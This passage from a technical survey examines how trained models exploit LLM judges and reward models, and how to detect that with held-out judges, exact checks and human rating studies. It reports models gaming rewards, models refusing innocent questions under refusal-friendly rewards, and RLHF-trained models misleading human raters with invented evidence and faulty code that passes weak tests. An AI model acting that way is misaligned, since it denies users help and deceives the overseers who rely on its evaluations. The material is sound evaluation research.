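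On medical questions, both judges' scores for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

A fall in the held-out judge's score while the steering judge's score rises is better evidence of exploitation than a widening gap between the two, because a difference in scale can widen the gap but can't make the scores move in opposite directions. For example, if one judge's scores are always half the other's, a model that improves from 40 to 60 on the more generous scale improves from 20 to 30 on the other, and the gap grows from 20 to 30 points without any exploitation.

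Yang and colleagues acknowledge one remaining explanation, that the stronger judge's own errors may change as the model changes, so they also looked at the answers. Late in training, many answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, which could satisfy criteria such as "well-organized" without adding content.

They also report the overclaim fraction, the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger judge rejects. It can reveal disagreement that doesn't show up in the gap. If each judge passes five of ten criteria with no overlap, the gap is zero but the overclaim fraction is 50%. In these experiments, almost all the errors were overclaims. The opposite error, where the training judge rejected a criterion that the stronger judge accepted, never exceeded 3.1% at step 600.

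Their remedy removes a random part of each rubric at every training step, so the model can't rely on any single criterion. Removing about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score on science questions over steps 400 to 600 from 50.4% to 57.4%. The training reward on the full rubric rose only from 94.8% to 95.7%, so that reward alone would have given little reason to prefer the better model.

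### An exact check that the judge never sees

When tasks have known answers, researchers can check the judge's verdicts against those answers instead of against another judge. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, calls this a hidden-anchor audit. A model answered grade-school maths problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and was then trained with DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted. A separate check compared the final answers with the correct ones, and neither the model nor the judge saw the result.

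Over two rounds, the 4-billion-parameter model's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94% on 1,319 test problems, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. The gap between the two grew by 23 points, from 51 before training to 74 after. Reporting only the final gap would attribute the judge's existing over-acceptance to optimisation.

Zhou also ran a control that rewarded correct answers and otherwise kept the training the same. The gap between acceptance and accuracy changed by less than one point, which ties the earlier growth to the use of the judge as the reward.

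The experiment deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's reasoning. The gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, because a judge can wrongly accept only those. A version of the test with normal reasoning had a starting accuracy of 84% and a gap of only 9 points. A single run in which acceptance doesn't rise also isn't enough to clear a method. When Zhou repeated the training with a Gemma model and five random seeds, acceptance rose significantly in three runs and didn't rise in the other two.

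Selection can widen the gap without any training, so the audit is directly relevant to weight-space search. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and then judge the programs itself. Its acceptance rate exceeded the true pass rate by 20 points for a program chosen at random and by 59 points for the program it rated best of the 16. Choosing the top-rated program raised the true pass rate only from 27% to 29%. The gap grew with the number of candidates, as the selection model predicts.

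Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, add a measure based on individual answers. Among the answers that earn a higher training reward than the starting model's answers, they calculate the share that a separate judge classifies as reward hacking. If this share is higher than the share among all answers, the reward gains are concentrated in bad answers.

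This pattern appeared in models that answer questions about images, including those trained with a reward that checked only the form of the outcome and strongly favoured refusal. Like the HH-RLHF scorer, that reward encouraged models to refuse innocent questions. A high failure rate doesn't prove that training caused each failure, because the starting model may have failed on the same prompts. Comparing each trained model's answers with the starting model's gives better evidence. With the refusal-friendly reward, the judge rated 54.9% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers worse than the starting model's. That share was 26.4% when the reward also checked the content of the answer.

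### When the judge shares the scorer's errors

A judge that was not used in a search can still make the same mistakes as the search scorer. If both overrate long answers, a search that exploits this will get high scores from both.

The earlier selection model, in which the search keeps the candidate with the highest T + E (true quality plus scorer error), can include such a judge. Let the judge's score be T + F. Assume that its error F is independent of T, has the same standard deviation as E, and has a correlation of c with E. On average, a candidate with an E of 1 then has an F of c, so the judge repeats that share of the inflation:

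judge's reading = real gain + c × inflation

The judge therefore reveals only the fraction 1 − c. With 1,000 candidates, and standard deviations of 1 for both quality and error, the search scorer reads 4.58 and the real gain is 2.29:

| Correlation c | Judge's reading | Share of the inflation revealed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.29 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 2.75 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 3.44 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 4.13 | 20% |
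| 1 | 4.58 | 0% |

At c = 0.5, a researcher would see a quarter of the reported gain disappear under the held-out judge, although half of it isn't real. Solving the formula for the real gain shows how much depends on c:

real gain = (judge's reading − c × search scorer's reading) / (1 − c)

For readings of 4.58 and 3.44, the real gain is 3.44 if c is 0, about 2.3 if c is 0.5, about 0.8 if c is 0.7, and about zero if c is 0.75. The held-out reading is thus an upper limit on the real gain, unless the two errors are negatively correlated.

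Adding more judges of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. If ten judges each have errors that correlate at 0.5 with the search scorer's, their expected average score is still 3.44, because averaging cancels only the errors they don't share with it. A less accurate judge also reveals less of the inflation. If its errors are twice as large as the search scorer's and the correlation is 0.5, its score is expected to be inflated by the same amount as the search scorer's.

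A partly correlated judge is even less useful for checking direction. In the earlier example, the user controls only the length of the answers. The search scorers gave (0.2, 0.8), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.2), but the real outcome was (0.5, 0.5) at every setting. Judges that share half of each error would give (0.35, 0.65), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.65, 0.35). The front becomes shorter, but the controllability score is still a perfect 1. The hypervolume falls only from 0.37 to about 0.36, although the real value is 0.25.

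Agreement between two scorers isn't enough to estimate c, because accurate scorers agree when they are both right. To estimate c, researchers need answers of known quality, such as maths answers with solutions or answers that people have rated. They can then calculate each scorer's error on those answers and correlate the errors. Noisy human ratings inflate the estimate of c, because each rating is subtracted from both scores and any mistake in it ends up in both errors.

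### What makes a judge independent

Training data are the most obvious source of shared errors. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons inherit the same annotators' mistakes. If the annotators of a harmlessness dataset never had to consider the downsides of refusing, a model trained on their comparisons will lack that information whatever its architecture. A team that trains its own scorers can split the comparisons into two sets and train the search scorer on one and the judge on the other. The scorers then won't share chance errors specific to one set, but they will still share any bias that runs through the whole dataset.

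Scorers can also share a pretrained base model, in which case both may miss whatever the base model misses. Models from one developer are likely to share training text and methods even when their sizes differ. Yao and colleagues judged Qwen3-VL models with a larger, much stronger model from the same family, which has 235 billion parameters.

Zhou's maths experiment gives some idea of how much these relationships matter. After training, judges of various sizes and families re-scored the model's answers. The table shows how often each accepted a wrong answer, and compares the rise with that of the training judge:

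| Judge | Before | After | Rise relative to the training judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 35% |

The last column is a rough counterpart of c. The larger Qwen models showed most of the inflation, while the models from other developers showed less. Gemma's acceptance rate had little room to rise, since it already accepted three quarters of the wrong answers. Llama's small rise also makes it look more reliable than it was, because its acceptance of correct answers fell from 75% to 65%, and by the end it could barely tell them from wrong ones.

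Requiring Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama to agree didn't restore reliability. Together they still accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training, up from 44%. Zhou cites earlier work in which ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking without eliminating it. In another run, all three judges supplied the training reward, and the share of wrong answers accepted by Qwen3-14B, which wasn't part of that reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

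Zhou got a much larger improvement by requiring the 4-billion-parameter judge to write down its own answer before assessing the candidate's. On a 128-problem subset, the judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when its instructions only told it to recalculate. Both versions could see the candidate's answer, but a judge that has already committed to its own answer is less likely to accept a plausible mistake.

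This method needs a judge that can solve the problem. In the coding experiment, it reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge but raised it from 59 to 64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge. Helpfulness and harmlessness have no single correct answer for a judge to write down, but the judge could list what a good reply must contain before reading the reply. Zhou suggests such committed rubrics as future work.

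### How a held-out judge stops being held out

Every time a team changes its method in response to a judge's scores, it selects slightly for that judge's errors. Suppose the team builds ten equally good versions of a method, and the judge's errors across versions have a standard deviation of 0.2. The version with the highest held-out score will, on average, appear about 0.31 better than it is. The team is then using the judge as a second search scorer, although over far fewer candidates than the first.

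*Rubric Dropout* shows how easily this can happen. The stronger judge graded each main run about 30 times, and the paper reports the highest score as the run's peak. It also uses that judge's scores to compare dropout rates from 20% to 60%. Choosing the best checkpoint or rate by these scores would favour whichever ones the judge happened to overrate. Yang and colleagues limit the problem by comparing averages over a fixed range of steps and by reporting every rate, including the 60% rate, which did worse than no dropout.

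Tuning a judge to agree with people has the same weakness. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a judge that rated software directories from 1 to 5. Its ratings exactly matched the reference ratings for 80% of the 15 directories used to tune its prompt, but with the same prompt they matched for only 51.9% of the full suite of 54. If the suite includes those 15 and the judge rated them the same way again, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

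Tuning explains only part of the drop. Senior engineers scored 15 of the directories, and a model tuned to their scores labelled the other 39, so for most of the suite the 51.9% figure measures agreement with another model. It was also the highest score among six versions that Wahi compared on the same 54 directories. The best version matched 28 directories and the others matched between 23 and 25, so part of its lead may be luck.

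For later work on improving prompts, Wahi kept some test cases away from the optimiser and released only their overall pass rate, so that the optimiser couldn't study individual failures. In the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 optimisation cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out ones, which Wahi considers good evidence of a general improvement. But 10.5 points is only two cases out of 19, and repeating an unchanged test could move the result by one case. If a team uses the held-out pass rate to decide which version to keep, it is also selecting on the held-out cases.

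Keeping two judges outside the search avoids much of the problem. The team can consult one during development and report how often it did so. The other scores only the final models, on prompts that nobody has used before. If disappointing scores from this second judge lead the team to revise the method, the next version needs a new judge.

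## Human evaluation of controllability claims

A held-out judge can't reveal an error that it shares with the search scorer, and neither can more judges of the same kind. People sometimes can, because they notice faults that nobody designed a scorer to detect. Asking people whether the answers are more helpful is also the most direct test of claim (c), that users get more helpful answers.

In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tuned an image generator with four reward models and found that one of them, HPS, eventually spoils the pictures with garish colours and vertical stripes. Human experts judged that the damage began at step 200. Ba and colleagues also examined reward statistics for 50 images of one prompt at each stage of training. Between steps 100 and 200, two of the four average scores rose and two fell, and neither the averages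 nor their spread showed a clear break. The average from CLIP, another of the four, fell steadily from 0.288 at step 100 to 0.159 at step 500, but the decline did not show that HPS was the cause or that the damage began at step 200.

### Why an overall win rate doesn't test control

In most human evaluations, raters choose the better of two methods' answers, and the reported result is how often each method won. This win rate doesn't measure controllability, because raters will probably prefer an unsteerable model that gives excellent answers to a steerable one that gives mediocre answers. The 70.8% win rate in the Model Swarms paper has this limitation, since it compares the searched models with the experts they started from.

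The user study by Ba and colleagues tested only quality, because it didn't vary a user's preference. Ten annotators compared pictures for 300 prompts, considering how well each picture matched its prompt and how attractive it was. They preferred the new method's pictures to the starting model's 76.3% of the time, and to those of a model tuned only on a reward model called HP 61.3% of the time. The second result is a useful check on HP, because HP's scores put the two methods in the opposite order. On a different set of prompts, the HP-only model beat the starting model on HP's score 90.3% of the time, compared with 85.2% for the new method.

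### Comparing two settings of one model

A test of control keeps the model and the prompt the same and changes only the stated preference:

1. Choose the prompts before seeing any answers, and include both risky and ordinary questions.
2. Generate an answer to each prompt at two settings, such as 80% helpfulness with 20% harmlessness, and the reverse.
3. Show raters the two answers in random order, without the settings.
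4. Ask which answer is more helpful and which is more harmless, and allow ties.
5. For each objective, calculate how often the stated preference predicts the raters' choice.

The last step gives a match rate:

match rate = (choices of the answer from the setting with more weight on the objective) / (all choices, leaving out ties)

A match rate of 50% means that the preference has no predictable effect, and a rate below 50% means that the control works backwards. Suppose raters see answers to 200 prompts. On helpfulness, they choose the helpfulness-heavy answer 120 times and the other one 40 times, with 40 ties, which gives a match rate of 75% excluding ties. On harmlessness, they choose the harmlessness-heavy answer 66 times and the other one 54 times, with 80 ties, which gives 55%. The helpfulness control works, but there is little sign that the harmlessness control does.

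The number of ties matters too. If raters call 190 of the 200 pairs a tie and their choices on the other ten all match the preference, the match rate is 100%, but users would seldom notice any effect. Testing only extreme settings doesn't show whether intermediate settings have a distinct effect, so some pairs should compare an extreme setting with an even split.

Raters who have just called an answer more helpful may also call it more harmless because they like it. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024), which steers a model with a separate reward model for each objective, addressed the same problem for an automatic judge. GPT-4 judged helpfulness and harmlessness in separate prompts, each with instructions to ignore the other quality. The helpfulness instructions told it to prefer a useful answer to a harmful question over a refusal. The same separation would suit human raters, ideally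 with different people judging each quality.

The GenARM instructions also show how hard it is to define helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Under the harmlessness prompt, the judge should disregard correctness but count misinformation as a harm. Under the helpfulness prompt, the judge should avoid favouring long answers but look for completeness and depth. Human raters given these conflicting instructions would have to decide which to follow.

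Raters who are asked only about the two objectives may not report that steering has ruined the answers, even if the questions are clear. A refusal to discuss yogurt, or a paragraph of nonsense, may be harmless. Raters should therefore also say whether each answer is an acceptable response to the prompt. They need to judge acceptability one answer at a time, because picking the better of two answers doesn't show whether both are bad. Mixing in answers from the starting model gives a baseline. If raters accept 90% of its answers but only 60% of those from the harmlessness-heavy setting, steering has made the answers worse in a way that the match rate doesn't measure.

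Comparing every setting with one fixed model, as Xu and colleagues did with GPT-4 on 500 prompts, requires fewer comparisons than comparing every pair. Eleven settings then need 11 sets of comparisons instead of 55. But results against a common opponent don't always predict a direct comparison. In another GenARM experiment, best-of-16 sampling had a higher length-adjusted score than GenARM against GPT-4's answers but lost to GenARM in direct comparisons at all three model sizes.

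### How many comparisons

Suppose researchers want a test that wrongly reports an effect only 5% of the time when the true match rate is 50%, and that detects a true rate of p 80% of the time. For a two-sided test, the number of comparisons they need, not counting ties, is approximately:

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

| True match rate | Comparisons needed | Rating time at 3 minutes each |
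|---|---|---|
| 55% | about 780 | 39 hours |
| 60% | about 194 | 10 hours |
| 65% | about 85 | 4 hours |
| 70% | about 47 | 2.5 hours |

Confirming a strong control therefore takes few comparisons. If 30% of pairs are ties, 47 usable comparisons require about 68 pairs. Raters can judge the same pairs on both objectives, but the chance of detecting both effects is lower than 80%, and would be 64% if the two results were independent.

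Detecting an effect takes much less data than measuring it. With 25 comparisons and an observed rate of 70%, the 95% interval extends about 18 points either side, from 52% to 88%. With 100 comparisons it extends 9 points, and with 400, 4.5 points. Showing that one method is more controllable than another is harder still, since researchers need about 360 comparisons for each method to tell a match rate of 70% from one of 60%.

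These figures assume that every comparison is independent, but several ratings of the same prompt are not. If one answer happens to contain an obvious mistake, everyone who reads it will probably prefer the other. With m ratings per prompt and a correlation of ρ between them, the effective number of ratings is:

effective number = total ratings / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If each of 50 prompts gets eight ratings, and ratings of the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the 400 ratings carry about as much information as 129 independent ones. Adding raters for those 50 prompts can't raise the effective number above 50/0.3, or about 167. One rating for each of 400 prompts would be much better, with several ratings on a small subset to measure how well raters agree. Ratings by the same person are also correlated, so ten raters with unusual tastes can mislead a study even if they read many pairs.

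### Human checks of steered models

*Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) includes an early human evaluation of averaged weights. It uses three pairs of opposing preferences: answers a schoolchild could understand or ones only a PhD student could, concise or very informative answers, and friendly or unfriendly ones. Taking one preference from each pair gives eight kinds of user. The paper's method, P-Soups, works like Rewarded Soups and averages the weights of the three experts that match a user's preferences. P-MORL, the main alternative, trains one model on all eight combinations and puts the preferences in the prompt.

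For each of 50 prompts and eight combinations, a judge compared two methods' answers on the three preferences separately. A method scored +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the sign of the total decided the comparison. GPT-4 and 24 crowdworkers both served as judges:

| Result, leaving out ties | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|
| P-Soups beats P-MORL | 53.0% | 43.8% |
| P-Soups, average against all rivals | 55.2% | 55.3% |
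| P-MORL, average against all rivals | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| P-Soups beats the starting model | 59.9% | 60.6% |
| P-MORL beats the starting model | 53.4% | 62.7% |

GPT-4 ranked P-Soups first, while people ranked P-MORL first. GPT-4 had also labelled the comparisons used to train the reward models, so it wasn't a held-out judge. But both methods learned from those labels, so GPT-4's role in labelling doesn't by itself explain why it favoured P-Soups.

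The difference between the two methods may also be smaller than it looks. The exact win rate, 43.79%, requires at least 153 comparisons that weren't ties, and there were at most 400 in total. If the comparisons were independent, the 95% interval would run from 39% to 49% with 400 of them and from 36% to 52% with 153. The real uncertainty is larger because the comparisons reused the same 50 prompts. Jang and colleagues had also chosen each model's checkpoint by its average reward on those prompts, and human judges can't remove any luck that this introduced.

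The study compares methods rather than two settings of one model, so it offers only indirect evidence of control. The starting model gave the same answer to all eight kinds of user. If another model also didn't adapt to the preferences, its wins with users who wanted simple answers would tend to become losses with users who wanted expert ones, and its overall win rate would be near 50%. A model tuned toward general preferences came close to that level, beating the starting model in 53.4% of the human comparisons. P-Soups and P-MORL scored 60.6% and 62.7%, which suggests that people noticed some steering. General quality may also have influenced the raters, so asking them to compare opposite settings directly would give clearer evidence.

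A more recent check, on the maths task for MAHALO, has the same limitation. Shen and colleagues asked three annotators whether answers to 100 problems were engaging:

| Judge | Original model | MAHALO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic judge (Qwen) | 46% | 85% | 39 points |
| Annotator 1 | 39% | 68% | 29 points |
| Annotator 2 | 62% | 91% | 29 points |
| Annotator 3 | 80% | 94% | 14 points |
| Majority of annotators | 64% | 87% | 23 points |

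All three annotators found an improvement, but a smaller one than the automatic judge measured. Annotator 3's starting rate, like GPT-4o's, was so high that it left little room for improvement. The annotators' majority vote matched the automatic judge on 77% of answers, with a moderate kappa of 0.45.

These results support the claim that training made the answers more engaging. They don't test the effect of the weights that a user can change, which was very small on this task. When Shen and colleagues moved all the weight from accuracy to engagement, the share of answers that the automatic judge found engaging rose only from 86.7% to 88.4%. Nearly all of the gain in engagement was present at every setting, although they describe this kind of control as smooth. Confirming a difference of 1.7 points with yes-or-no labels would take about 5,700 answers per setting. Direct comparisons of answers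 to the same problem would be more sensitive, and if raters couldn't tell the two settings apart, users probably couldn't either.

People can also check whether an automatic detector of reward hacking works. Ba and colleagues had human experts label 200 images, then asked three models that can interpret images to identify the damaged ones. GPT-4o agreed with the experts on 90.5% of the images, Qwen3-VL-32B on 87.5% and GLM-4.5V on 84.0%. These figures are encouraging but hard to interpret, because the paper doesn't report how many images were damaged or how often the experts agreed with each other. If the experts had labeled 85% of the images as normal, a detector that never reported a problem would agree with them on 85% of the images.

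Their detector also works from descriptions of the damage that each reward model typically causes, so it is good at recognising known kinds of damage. At $0.015 per check, it can run throughout training. A new kind of damage might not match any of the descriptions, so people would still need to look at some of the images.

### When raters make the same mistakes

Human judgement isn't fully independent of a reward model trained on human choices. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) cites earlier research in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. If the reward model has the same biases, a search that exploits them would impress human raters too.

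Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning on such rewards makes models more convincing without making them more correct. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, programmers had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Raters earned more for correct decisions and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

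| Task and reward used in training | Rise in human approval | Raters' error rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Training barely changed the models' correctness. Raters did worse than chance at judging answers from models trained with the task-specific reward. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after this training, raters accepted 41.0% of answers before it and 65.1% after. Trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and wrote faulty programs that still passed simple tests.

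The programming reward shows how a scorer and its human checkers can share a weakness. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two people. True correctness correlated with them at only 0.49.

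The experiments used two 7-billion-parameter models and raters with strict time limits, so the size of the effect may differ for other models or more careful raters. They still show that human approval can rise without real improvement. In a controllability study, the helpfulness-heavy setting could achieve a high match rate by sounding more convincing. Including some questions with known answers would help detect this, because researchers could check whether raters were more likely to accept wrong answers from that setting.

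Length needs a similar check. If the helpfulness-heavy answers are usually longer, researchers can calculate a separate match rate for pairs of similar length. A drop from 75% overall to 55% among those pairs would suggest that raters were mostly responding to length, although pairs of similar length may also differ less in other ways.

Raters can also disagree without either being mistaken. One may think that refusing to list animals to hunt is the more harmless response, while another sees no harm in the list. Direct comparisons reduce the effect of different standards, since a strict rater and a lenient one can still agree on which answer is more engaging, but they don't settle differences in values. Studies should therefore report how results vary between raters as well as the majority's choice. In Personalized Soups, raters judged answers against preferences that the researchers had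 assigned. This tests whether an answer fits a description, but a person who holds the preference might still be dissatisfied with the answer.

### Combining judges and people

Human evaluation is slower and more expensive than automatic scoring. Wen and colleagues paid $1.50 to $3 for each three-minute judgement, so 780 judgements would cost between $1,170 and $2,340. In their paper on MOC, He and colleagues left out human evaluation, citing standard practice, but a basic test of one control needs only a few hours of reading.

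A reasonable compromise is to re-score every answer with held-out judges and have people rate two samples of answer pairs. One sample comes from pairs where the judges disagree about which answer is more helpful or more harmless, because human ratings can show which judge is wrong. The other is drawn at random from all pairs, because the first sample leaves out cases where every judge makes the same mistake.

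Reward models can disagree too often for disagreement to be useful in choosing cases. For the main method that Ba and colleagues tested, all four reward models scored the new image above the starting model's on 17.1% of prompts and below it on 2.4%. The results were mixed on the remaining 80%. Much of this disagreement is legitimate, because some of the models measure how well an image matches the prompt and others measure its appeal. The judges in this protocol should therefore measure the same quality, and if they still disagree often, people can review a random sample of the disputed pairs.

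Researchers must also weight the results, because disputed pairs are overrepresented. Suppose the judges disagree on 20% of all pairs. People read 150 disputed pairs and 150 random ones, of which about 30 will also be disputed:

| Type of pair | Share of all pairs | Pairs that people read | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges disagree | 20% | 180 | 50% |
| Judges agree | 80% | 120 | 75% |

Pooling the 300 ratings gives a match rate of 60%. Weighting each group by its share of all pairs gives 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 75% = 70%, which is the better estimate of what users would experience.

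This mixed sample makes the overall estimate slightly less precise than 300 random pairs would, with an interval of about ±6.4 points instead of ±5.2, but it narrows the interval for disputed pairs from about ±13 points to ±7. A random sample is better for a team that only wants to know whether the control works, while the mixed sample is more useful if the team also wants to know which judge to trust on the thousands of answers that nobody will read.
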